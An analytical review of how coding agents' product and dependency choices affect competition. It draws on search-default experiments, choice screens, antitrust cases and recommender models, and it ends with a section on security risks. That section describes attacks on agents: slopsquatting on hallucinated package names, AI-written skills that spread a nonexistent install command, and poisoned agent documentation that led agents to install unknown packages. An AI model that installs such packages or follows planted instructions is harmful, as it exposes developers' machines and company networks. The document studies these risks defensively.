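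The evidence on how Google users behave does apply to coding agents, perhaps more strongly. Someone who dislikes the top search results can scroll down, whereas a coding agent usually installs one product, and users approve nearly all of its requests for permission. Telling users about a bias may not change their behaviour much. In a survey by Jürgensmeier and Skiera, most consumers already believed that Amazon favours its own products, but they were unlikely to buy less from it as a result.

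An agent's maker would probably have a better efficiency defence than Google had. It could point to the benefits of familiar tools and of getting several services from one company. Shops have also long sold their own brands next to other companies' products, and Farronato and colleagues note that promoting new products in this way can increase choice and lower prices. But the maker would need evidence for its claim. Anthropic, for example, could have Claude Code build the same programs with Anthropic's software kit and with OpenAI's, then publish the costs and error rates. If Anthropic's kit did no better, the defence would fail. If it did better only because Anthropic had given the agent instructions for its own kit and none for OpenAI's, the result would resemble Google's boxes, which also gave one service help its rivals did not get.

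The Google remedy would also need changes to work for agents. Google could comply by removing the boxes or by letting rivals into them on the same terms, but an agent that needs one database can't give two suppliers the same place in a program. An authority could require equal treatment before the agent chooses, for example by making the company accept rivals' instruction files on the same terms as its own, or by having the agent ask the user when its maker's product is one of several good options. Asking would take the user a few seconds, but many users might approve the first suggestion anyway.

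## What experiments on default settings show

Search engines provide the best evidence on whether people keep the option they start with. Most people start with Google as their default and can change it in a few clicks. Google therefore argues that its users stay because it is better, while antitrust authorities argue that the default keeps them there.

### A field experiment with Google and Bing

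In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by paying people to try Microsoft's Bing. They recruited US participants from an online survey panel in March and April 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. The final analysis covers 1,461 people who used Chrome or Edge on a computer, 96% of whom started with Google.

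Besides a small control group, the researchers randomly assigned the Google users to three groups:

- In the active-choice group (149 people), they asked which search engine each person wanted as the default and explained how to set it.
- In the paid-switch group, they offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. They then asked participants to choose a default again, with no payment attached.
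- In the changed-default group (136 people), they offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions.

Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference. Only 1.2% of the Google users in the active-choice group switched to Bing. Among the few participants who had started with Bing, 14% switched to Google when asked, so asking everyone to choose could increase Google's share.

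Payment had a much larger effect. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share of searches to 31% during the two weeks, which suggests that many people cared little which search engine they used. The share was 64% at $10 and 74% at $25, so some people strongly preferred Google. After the payments ended, 33% of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing. The active-choice group had made the same choice without first using Bing, so the two weeks of experience must explain most of the difference between the groups.

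In the changed-default group, 81% accepted the offer. Nobody reminded them to switch back after the two days, and many didn't. Among those who had switched, Bing's share was still 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

### Inattention, habit and mistaken beliefs

The researchers asked some of the people who had kept Bing why they had done so. In the changed-default group, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. In the paid-switch group, where people could give several reasons, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

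To separate these causes, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of how many people use the search engine that isn't their default. In simplified form:

share = (1 − φ) · S(q − c)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default, *q* is how much better or worse people think the alternative is, and *c* is the cost of switching. *S* gives the fraction of attentive people who would choose the alternative. If half of attentive people would choose it and φ is 34%, only 33% of all users end up with it.

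The estimate of φ was 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 41%. The switching cost was less than half a cent per two weeks. Before trying Bing, the typical Chrome user needed a payment of $3.20 to use it for two weeks. After trying it, the typical user needed $2.99. This 21-cent drop affected many choices because so many people were close to indifferent.

The model does not distinguish learning that Bing is good from getting used to it, since both make Bing more attractive. Allcott and colleagues report that modeling the change as habit instead barely changes the predicted market shares. The experiment therefore separates inattention from the effects of experience better than it separates habit from corrected beliefs.

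The researchers then used the model to predict what would happen to the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing, under different conditions.

| Condition | Google's share | Change in benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Everybody makes an active choice | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everybody has correct beliefs about quality | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Both of these | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
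| Choice screen in Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

Mistaken beliefs explain more of Google's advantage than inattention does. Correcting them would cut Google's share by 9 percentage points, while only asking users to choose a search engine would not cut it at all. But asking them to choose would provide most of the benefit to users, mainly by letting people who had never changed Edge's default return to Google. A remedy can therefore help users without helping competitors, whereas making Bing the default everywhere would greatly increase Bing's share but make people who prefer Google much worse off.

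The result for data sharing is less certain. It depends on a separate estimate that Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing users click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. It also assumes that people respond weakly to better results. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, they rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

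The participants were younger and more educated than US adults in general, and the experiment didn't cover phones, where switching may be harder. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, one had consulted for Google on litigation, and Bing supplied data. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) describe an experiment that should provide evidence on phones, though they were still collecting data when they wrote the paper. The experiment changes the default search engine on participants' iPhones, and some groups choose from a list that puts Google last or leaves it out.

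### Choice screens in Europe

European regulators have tried active choice on a much larger scale. From 2010, Microsoft had to show Windows users in Europe a choice screen that asked them to pick a browser. In *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, Vasquez Duque (2025) compared Europe with other high-income countries and found that the screen reduced the share of Microsoft's Internet Explorer by about 2%. He also estimates that the Digital Markets Act, which introduced new choice screens in March 2024, reduced Google Search's share by less than 1% and Chrome's by less than 2.5%.

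He takes these small effects as a sign that market shares mostly reflect what people want. The paid-switch results suggest that people may instead choose Google because they have never properly tried Bing. A choice screen can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't give people any experience of the alternatives before they choose.

Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, found that interventions in Russia and Turkey cut Google's share by more than 10 percentage points, compared with less than one point in the European Economic Area. Turkey, which didn't use a choice screen, stopped Google from requiring phone makers to set Google as the default, and Huawei then switched to the Russian search engine Yandex. Russia used a choice screen, but it also banned exclusive deals, and Yandex was already a strong competitor there. These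 cases suggest that changing the default, or having a rival people already know, matters more than asking users to choose.

Some design choices seem to matter little for search. Google at first made rivals bid for places on its European Android choice screen, then began showing the five most popular search engines for free. Decarolis and colleagues found that this change had no significant effect on Google's market share.

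The response was stronger for browsers. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with that in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. From 15 months after the Digital Markets Act's choice screens appeared, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and iPads than it would otherwise have been, and 12% higher on Android. A November revision put the figures at 91% and 13%, according to *Browser choice screens lifted Firefox usage in Europe, researchers find* (Nordqvist, 2026).

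Timing probably explains the gap. Apple showed the screen to existing users when they opened its browser, Safari, while Android showed it mainly on new devices. On Apple's devices, Firefox use was about 12% higher in the first month and 43% higher in the second, while use on Android barely changed at first. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw a screen.

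Design may also have contributed. Apple's first version let people postpone the choice, but a later version didn't, and also put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. On most Android phones, Chrome kept its place there even if the user chose another browser. The two systems differed in several ways, so the study can't measure the effect of each difference.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provided the data and employs two of the researchers. Their result is compatible with the small effects on Chrome and Google, because a browser with few users can double its use without reducing the leader's use by much. That increase could be very valuable to a small supplier.

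The order of the options matters too. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) reports an experiment in which people set up simulated phones and computers. Moving Chrome from first to fourth place reduced the share of people who chose it by 7 percentage points, or 11%. Preinstalled browsers from Samsung and Microsoft lost 6 points, or 38% of their share.

Britain's competition authority is due to make a final decision on a choice screen for search engines by the end of 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out* that the plan reserves five places for the most popular search engines and leaves seven for the rest. If 25 search engines qualify, each of the smaller ones would appear on 35% of screens. Google's rival DuckDuckGo also objects that 30 million existing phones wouldn't show the screen at all. The results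 from Apple's devices support this second objection.

### The US case over paid defaults

Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android phones. The US Department of Justice sued Google over the default agreements in 2020, and in August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Judge Amit Mehta found that habit, Google's brand and "choice friction" together create a powerful default effect, as quoted in a critical commentary from the International Center for Law & Economics.

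In September 2025, Mehta ordered remedies that let Google keep paying to be the default search engine but limited the agreements to one year. He also required Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. In the model by Allcott and colleagues, data sharing has almost no effect on market shares. One-year contracts could help if rivals outbid Google more often, but users keep the same default if Google wins the new contract.

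Mehta's remedies barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's generative AI app, Gemini, as well as its search engine and browser. The ban affects how an AI assistant gets onto a phone, but not which products the assistant recommends once it's there.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, government lawyers asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states also want the court to ban payments for default placement, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the monopoly ruling overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice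 Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The experiment gives each side some support. Most people prefer Google when asked, but the default stops them from discovering that they might like Bing. A ban on payments could increase competition, but the model predicts that users would be much worse off in the short run if the ban led to Bing becoming the default everywhere. The model leaves out possible later benefits, such as search companies investing more in quality.

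### From a search default to an agent's pick

The evidence on search engines applies most directly to which agent people use. An assistant that comes with a phone or an office program is a default, just as a preset search engine is. Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect companies to preset language models and chatbots as they now preset search engines, though they find the economic effects less clear-cut than critics claim. Many people will probably keep a preinstalled agent, and a choice screen will probably have more effect if existing users see it as well as new ones.

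Applying this evidence to an agent's choices requires more caution. Inattention could keep a developer on the database an agent picked, as it keeps people on a default search engine, but the developer may know less about the alternatives. Most Google users have at least heard of Bing, while a developer may never see the names of the databases the agent rejected.

People learned about Bing's quality by using it themselves, but a developer whose agent writes all the queries may use a database for months and learn little about it. The agent's own beliefs, which come from its training and what it reads, may be the ones that matter. A trial period with a rival product, the most promising remedy for search, might therefore do little for databases unless someone compares the results.

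The largest difference is in how much work it takes to switch. Changing a search engine takes almost no effort, but replacing a database gets harder with each file that uses it, and agents may carry an early choice into later files. The work also depends on the replacement. Moving from one PostgreSQL host to another may mostly mean copying the data and changing the connection settings, while moving to MongoDB, which stores data in a different form, means redesigning the tables and rewriting the queries.

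An agent can reduce the work of switching software in ways that a browser setting can't. Even after a program is finished, the user can ask the agent to rewrite the queries, convert the data and run the tests. The user still has to arrange any new contract and accept the risk of lost data or downtime. If agents become good at such migrations, an early choice could become much easier to reverse.

However, the search experiment suggests that easy switching isn't enough by itself. Google users could already switch with almost no effort, and hardly any did when asked. A database may get more attention because users receive a monthly bill for it or notice it slowing down as the program grows. A user could also tell an agent to review the project's suppliers every few months, so the user wouldn't have to remember to do it. But if the same agent reviews its own earlier picks, it may approve them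 again.

Economic theory also suggests that the effect of an agent's defaults depends on the size of its developer. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, uses a model of search to argue that defaults covering a large share of users usually harm consumers when a dominant company sets them, while narrower defaults can help smaller rivals enter and invest. If the same reasoning holds for AI agents, which the paper does not study, a new coding agent that favours its developer's small cloud service could increase competition, even if the same preference in a dominant agent would reduce it.

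### How often people overrule an agent

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of requests to run commands, perhaps because people are more willing to object while the work is still a proposal. Developers are also less likely to merge agent-written pull requests that add a dependency.

Neither finding shows how often users override an agent's choice of product, because people may have objected to something else. Researchers would need to measure how often users replace a product when they can see that an agent chose it. Even that rate would be hard to interpret, because a user who keeps PostgreSQL may have considered it carefully or never noticed it.

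Researchers could adapt the search experiment to separate these possibilities. In one group, a coding agent would start each new project with one of two equally suitable databases, chosen at random, and researchers would check after two months which projects had switched. In another group, the agent would ask the developer to choose between the two. A third group would build a small program with each database and see the costs and error rates before choosing.

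If developers kept whichever database they were given but split differently when asked to choose, inattention would explain much of the agent's influence. If their choices changed only after seeing both programs, the main problem would be a lack of information, which a simple question from the agent would do little to fix. The researchers could also offer free migration to half the projects to find out how many developers wanted to switch but had put it off because of the work.

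## Models and data on whether recommendations concentrate markets

If few developers replace the database an agent picks, that database gains customers. The market becomes more concentrated only if agents tend to favour the same suppliers, or if each pick of a supplier makes later picks of it more likely. Long before AI agents existed, economists studied whether recommendations concentrate markets in the case of recommender systems, the software behind lists such as "customers who bought this also bought".

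### How recommending what sells can narrow a market

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, begin with a market of two products, white and black. Left alone, each customer buys white with probability *p*. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far. The customer accepts the suggestion with probability *r* and otherwise sticks to their own choice. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore:

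- p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead
- p(1 − r) if black is ahead

If *p* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.5, the next customer has an 85% chance of buying white when white is ahead and a 35% chance when it is behind. Each purchase adds to the sales record used for the next recommendation, so white's market share eventually settles at one of these two figures. It settles at 85% about three-quarters of the time. In the remaining cases, a few early sales put black ahead, and it ends up with 65% of the market even though most customers would have chosen white without a recommendation.

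The researchers then simulated 50 customers and 50 products. Each customer knew most of the mainstream products and a few that suited their own tastes. One recommender used collaborative filtering, which looks for customers with similar purchases and suggests what that group bought most. Another did the same but marked down products popular with everybody. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs. As before, a higher Gini index means a more uneven spread.

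| | No recommender | Basic version | Version that marks down popular products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products the average customer knows | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Different products the average customer buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

With the second version, each customer bought a wider range of products, yet total sales became slightly more concentrated because the recommender introduced similar people to the same new products. Neither version could help a product with no sales history, however well it suited someone.

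Whether a recommender increases concentration depends on what it replaces. In the same simulation, a list of the five best sellers produced a Gini index of 0.85, so a shop that replaced its best-seller list with either recommender would reduce concentration.

### Field experiments that disagree

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the prediction in an experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer. The experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer randomly assigned about a tenth of visitors to see other products viewed by people who had viewed the same item, and another tenth to see other products bought by people who had bought it. The control group saw no recommendations.

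Both kinds of recommendation made total sales significantly more concentrated. With recommendations based on purchases, the best-selling subcategory took 5.6% of sales, compared with 2.2% in the control group, and the top five took 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. A subcategory is a type of product, such as speakers or desktop computers. The variety each person bought did not change significantly overall, but a change would be hard to detect because most buyers bought only one item.

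Recommendations increased sales of niche products, but popular products gained more. A small seller could therefore earn more while losing market share. The experiment was also short for a test of feedback, because the retailer updated the recommendations every three days and new purchases could influence them only a few times.

A Spotify experiment had nearly the opposite result. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports that personalised podcast recommendations reduced the variety each user listened to but increased the variety across all users. The comparison group received the most popular podcasts among people of similar age and background, whereas Lee and Hosanagar's control group received no recommendations. Spotify had in effect replaced a best-seller list with personalised recommendations, a change that also lowers concentration in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation.

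The effect on concentration also depends on how the recommender works. Lee and Hosanagar cite earlier studies in which recommenders that match product features to a user's tastes, instead of using other people's purchases, spread sales more widely. A coding agent can resemble either kind. It works much like a purchase-based recommender when it recalls a library that appears often in its training data, but it is closer to matching features when it reads documentation and compares it with the project's needs. A developer without an agent might also have chosen by popularity, by copying the top search result or picking the library with the most stars.

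### From agents' picks to market shares

Agents could concentrate markets in three steps. An agent gives many users the same default, the code those users produce enters the training data of later models, and suppliers adapt to what agents pick. The audits measured the defaults directly, but researchers have measured only parts of the other two steps.

A product's share of new projects depends on how often each agent picks it and how many projects each agent handles:

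share of new projects = Σ (agent's share of projects × agent's pick rate)

Claude Code picked Bun 63% of the time, and Codex picked it 13% of the time. If developers used the two agents equally, Bun would get (0.5 × 63%) + (0.5 × 13%) = 38% of picks. If Claude Code handled 80% of projects and Codex 20%, Bun would get 53%. If the split were reversed, it would get 23%. Bun's share could therefore more than double if developers switched agents, even if Bun and both agents stayed the same.

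These figures are illustrative because the pick rates come from small samples and the formula assumes that agents make every choice and users keep the result. If people made half the choices themselves and picked Bun 10% of the time, Bun's share would fall from 53% to about 32%.

Economists often measure concentration across a whole market by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and *n* suppliers of equal size score 1/*n*. The table applies this index to an invented market with four databases. Each agent picks its favourite 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time.

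| Who chooses | A | B | C | D | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers themselves | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.30 |
| One agent that favours A | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.73 |
| Two agents that favour A and B, used equally | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 0.41 |
| The same two agents, split 80–20 | 69% | 21% | 5% | 5% | 0.53 |
| Four agents with different favourites, used equally | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |

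With four agents, the market is less concentrated than when developers chose for themselves, even though each agent's recommendations are heavily skewed. An audit of one agent therefore can't show whether a market is becoming concentrated. Determining that also requires data on what the other agents recommend most and how many people use each agent.

The sum of squares also reflects how many suppliers remain, which the Gini index may not. If C and D went out of business and A and B split the market equally, the Gini index for the surviving suppliers would be 0, the value for perfect equality. The sum of squares would be 0.5, because only two suppliers would be left.

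### Code that trains the next model

The second step, the training loop that Ong describes, increases a common tool's lead only if agents pick the tool more often than it appears in existing code. Suppose a library is in half of all projects and agents write half of the new ones. If agents pick it 70% of the time and people still pick it 50% of the time, it will be in 60% of new projects, and the next model's training data will contain more of it. If agents pick it only 40% of the time, its share of new projects falls to 45%.

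The evidence is mixed on whether recommendations concentrate markets. The older models that Twist and colleagues tested used Python more than its share of public code would suggest, so their output would raise Python's share of later training data. But Claude models chose the newer pnpm more often than the long-established npm, which would reduce npm's lead.

Two links in the loop have experimental support. Blankenstein and colleagues showed that extra training text about one service made a small model pick it more often, though the effect soon levelled off. Gu and colleagues found that the programs models write in rare languages often fail before they can run. Of the 3,011 Erlang programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, 2,824 did not compile, compared with 744 in C++. An agent that tests its own work would detect these failures and might return to a language it handles better.

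Gu and colleagues infer the rest of the loop and acknowledge that it is an open question how to separate AI's contribution from advantages popular languages already had. Model developers can also interrupt the loop, for example by filtering training data or by rewarding a wider range of tools in later training. A direct test would train several generations of a small model, each partly on code written by the previous one, and record how the model's picks change.

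### What package data can show

Use of software packages was highly concentrated before coding agents became common. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) counts about 840,000 JavaScript projects published as packages on npm, but only about 393,000 projects that any other project has ever used as a dependency. High concentration today is therefore weak evidence that agents caused it.

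*ADK Arena* (2026) compares 51 agent-building toolkits and finds that the top five account for more than 93% of monthly downloads. LangChain is one of the five, but the agents in Armature's audit almost never picked it. Existing users and automated downloads probably explain its place in the top five more than coding agents' recommendations do.

Twist and Zhang offer some evidence against narrowing. The 2,128 dependencies that agents added to established projects included 1,119 different libraries. But much of this variety came from a few pull requests that set up whole new projects, and the study did not compare agents with human developers. One library can also dominate even when agents use many different ones. React appeared in 1,013 of the 2,847 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests that imported any outside library.

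*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) relates developers' use of AI to the number of libraries they try for the first time. Data on individual developers could be misleading for the reason Fleder and Hosanagar identified. Even if AI leads each developer to try more libraries, they may all be trying the same ones. It would be more useful to compare the combined choices of developers who use agents with those of similar developers who don't, in new projects of the same kind.

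### Suppliers that adapt or stop publishing

Retailers already edit their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations, and Allouah and colleagues showed that rewriting a product description can increase sales to a shopping agent. Neither fact shows whether such editing concentrates markets. A small seller can rewrite a page as cheaply as a large one, but a large seller can afford to test many versions on every agent. An article in ProMarket argues that conversational AI moves attention from best sellers to established brands, which would make cheaper or newer products less visible.

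Some suppliers may leave instead. Many maintainers of free software earn money or recognition when people read their documentation, report bugs or buy a paid add-on. An agent can use the software without sending anyone to the documentation. The creator of Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, says visits to its documentation have fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue close to 80%, even though the software is more popular than ever.

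Koren and colleagues build this into an economic model. A developer incurs a cost to write a package, learns how good it is, and publishes it only if the expected reward from direct users covers the cost of sharing it. AI makes packages cheaper to build and easier to use, which encourages publication, but it also reduces the number of direct users. If maintainers earn only from direct users, the loss of those users outweighs the encouragement to publish in the long run, so fewer packages are available and users are worse off despite the productivity gains.

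If only professional programmers use the agents and everyone else still uses software directly, the model instead predicts more packages of higher average quality. The conclusion would also change if maintainers found another source of income, but under plausible assumptions that source would have to keep their income per user close to its current level. The agents in this model don't favour popular packages, so the model describes a way for choice to shrink even without that bias.

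### Prices when AI recommends or buys

Market shares also depend on prices, which sellers can change once they know how agents choose. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market with three products, A, B and C, ranked from highest to lowest quality. An online shop carries two of them, and without AI its customers never see the third. They compare this with two kinds of AI that can reach all three products and know exactly how much each customer values quality. An assistant recommends the best two and lets the customer choose. An agent picks the best one, and the customer only approves the purchase.

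In this model, customers who compare two products for themselves give full weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, differs proportionally more between the two products, and too little weight to the other attribute.

That mistake is why accurate recommendations can leave some buyers worse off. Take a customer for whom laptop A is worth $1,000, B $800 and C $400. Whenever price stands out, the customer counts only 80% of a laptop's value. The prices here are invented:

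1. Without AI, the customer compares A at $600 with C at $230. Price stands out, so A seems to offer 800 − 600 = $200 of benefit and C 320 − 230 = $90. The customer buys A, and the true benefit is 1,000 − 600 = $400.
2. With the assistant, B becomes available at $420, and competition lowers A's price to $590. The assistant correctly ranks A first, with a true benefit of $410, and B second, with $380.
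3. Price stands out again. A now seems to offer 800 − 590 = $210 and B 640 − 420 = $220, so the customer buys B.

The customer gets $380 of benefit instead of $400, even though the best laptop became cheaper and the assistant ranked it first. The loss comes from the second product the assistant showed next to it. An agent that picked A directly would have avoided this loss, and so could an assistant that chose the second product more carefully than the one in the model does.

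Sellers don't always compete harder when they are recommended more widely. For example, an AI assistant may show seller B alongside C to customers who care little about quality, and alongside A to those who care more. B charges everyone the same price, so cutting it to win customers from C also reduces what B earns from everyone else. B may instead give up the first group and charge the second more, which lets A raise its price too. If the shop already carried A and B before it used AI, both can end up more expensive than they were without it.

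An agent that buys directly can also lead to higher prices. It gives quality its full value, so sellers of better products can charge a bigger premium than when customers focused on price. Whether customers benefit overall depends on whether their gains from the extra product and better choices outweigh the higher prices.

A concentration index can be calculated from the model's formulas, though the paper doesn't report one. If the shop carries A and C, they always split sales two to one without AI, for an index of 0.56. With the agent, if the qualities of A, B and C are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, A gets 59.5% of sales, B 32.4% and C 8.1%, which lowers the index to 0.47. The market becomes less concentrated even though every customer uses the same agent, because the agent brings in another seller and picks differently for different people.

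Both conditions may fail in practice, because agents often receive vague requests and may search only one catalogue. Guo and colleagues assume no errors about customers' preferences and no bias towards particular sellers, and don't consider sellers entering or leaving the market.

### Forces against concentration

Disagreement between agents is probably the strongest protection against market concentration. The three coding agents in Armature's audit all chose the same vendor in only 42% of cases. Disagreement helps most when developers are split among several agents, as the invented database market shows, and less if those agents run on the same underlying model. It does little in markets such as payments, where the agents have the same top choice.

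Agents can also consider more options than people do, as the shopping agents in Wadi and Ma's experiments did. But a wider search spreads sales across more products only if the agents' final choices differ, and agents that apply the same criteria may all choose the same product.

Newer coding agents often write a feature themselves instead of picking a supplier. This takes business away from suppliers but doesn't necessarily make the remaining market less concentrated. If custom code replaces the same fraction of every supplier's sales, the market shrinks but market shares stay the same. If it mostly replaces small, simple services, large suppliers end up with a bigger share of what is left. Custom code, such as a homemade login system, also doesn't become a rival product that other developers can adopt.

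Model updates can change market shares, so a supplier's lead may not last. The concentration index doesn't measure this turnover, because it has the same value whether one company leads for ten years or a different company leads each year. Frequent changes give new suppliers more chances, but they also make it risky to invest in a product whose sales depend on the next model.

For software, these changes mainly affect new projects. Suppose agents pick database A for every new project one year and database B for every new project the next, both years produce the same number of projects, and nobody switches. The index for each year's new projects is 1, the highest possible value, but the index for all the projects together is 0.5, because A and B each have half of them.

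## Security consequences of agents choosing dependencies

An agent's choice of dependency affects security as well as sales, because the dependency's code runs on the developer's computer and later inside the finished program. The agent may install a package that is fake, outdated or abandoned. It may install a good package that many other programs also use, so that one flaw affects them all. Or it may write the feature itself and make mistakes that using an established library would have prevented.

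### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. *Slopsquatting*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, shows ChatGPT suggesting a plausible package to fix an error in a Python program. The installation failed because PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, had no package with that name.

Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, so an attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent and wait for somebody to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and wastes a minute.

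The best-known measurement of how often models invent package names comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) used the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist. DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the commercial ones, but the best 2026 model was no better than the best 2024 model.

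These rates depend on how researchers count. Churilov's first versions gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they treated correct code as wrong when a library's name in code differs from its name in the registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that some earlier methods also counted modules that come with the programming language as hallucinated packages, which can inflate the rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

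All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of these names differ by one character from the name of a real package. The registries' rules prevent some of the attacks. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of more than 100 invented Python names, its security team replied that outsiders could register only 41 of them.

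Churilov's list was public by mistake for about six months. In that time, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. They registered the published names at no higher a rate than the rest, but the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

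These models had no tools, whereas a coding agent can search a registry and learn from a failed installation that a name is wrong. Agents therefore probably end up with invented packages at a rate much lower than 3.6–5.0%. But if an attacker has already registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no warning.

### Cases in real projects

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen of Aikido, which sells security software, traced an invented package name through public code. In October 2025, somebody published 47 AI-written skills for agents, apparently without checking them. At least two included an instruction to run react-codeshift, a package that didn't exist but whose name resembles those of two real tools. People copied the skills, and the instruction eventually appeared in 237 code repositories.

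Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, before any attacker did, and published an empty package under it. Automated scanners usually download a new package on its first day and then stop, but this one kept getting one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill. That's plausible, but he published only a few days of figures, and download counts don't show who made the requests.

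*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on a larger field test. An Israeli startup examined the documentation that 6,214 company websites provide for AI agents. On 120 sites, the documentation pointed to a package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that sent back a signal when they ran. The first signal came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen followed from other companies. This time the records did identify agents that had been involved: Claude, Codex and one called Hermes.

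The agents may not have invented these names. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, the documentation may be out of date as well as invented. The researchers couldn't calculate a failure rate because they couldn't count the agents that read the same pages and installed nothing. Other research, including Bagmar and Saraf's *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), has shown that outsiders can deliberately influence which package an agent installs.

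PhantomRaven, which Koi Security reported in October 2025, is the best-known case of malicious packages using names that AI models tend to invent. The packages appeared to have no dependencies but fetched code from an outside server during installation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the campaign involved 126 npm packages and 86,434 downloads since August 2025, and that some of the names exploited this tendency. Neither figure measures how many people installed a package because an AI recommended it.

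It's also uncertain who was responsible for all of PhantomRaven. Endor Labs' *The Return of PhantomRaven* describes 88 more packages in three later waves, but the company has since added a claim that a security researcher made them for an experiment. PhantomRaven therefore shows that somebody used invented names to distribute harmful code, but it is weaker evidence that criminals are doing so.

### Old versions and abandoned projects

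An agent can also choose the wrong version of a real package. Most of the models in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* tended to specify the same outdated releases, which had known flaws. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested whether current agents still do something similar. They gave 60 tasks, three times each, to Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each task asked for a feature that a popular package could provide, without naming the package.

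The table shows how often the agent used the expected package but didn't allow its latest release.

| Source of the package | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automation) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

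GitHub Actions accounts for most of the problem. Excluding it, the rates fall to 10% for Claude Code and 22% for OpenCode. GitHub Actions has no command that fetches the latest version, so both agents wrote a version number from memory. In Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used installation commands that look up the newest release, so it did no harm that their training data ended months earlier.

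An old version isn't necessarily unsafe. Sharma and colleagues counted every version but the latest as stale, whether or not it had a known flaw. Some old versions were chosen deliberately, such as an early release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on Java 7.

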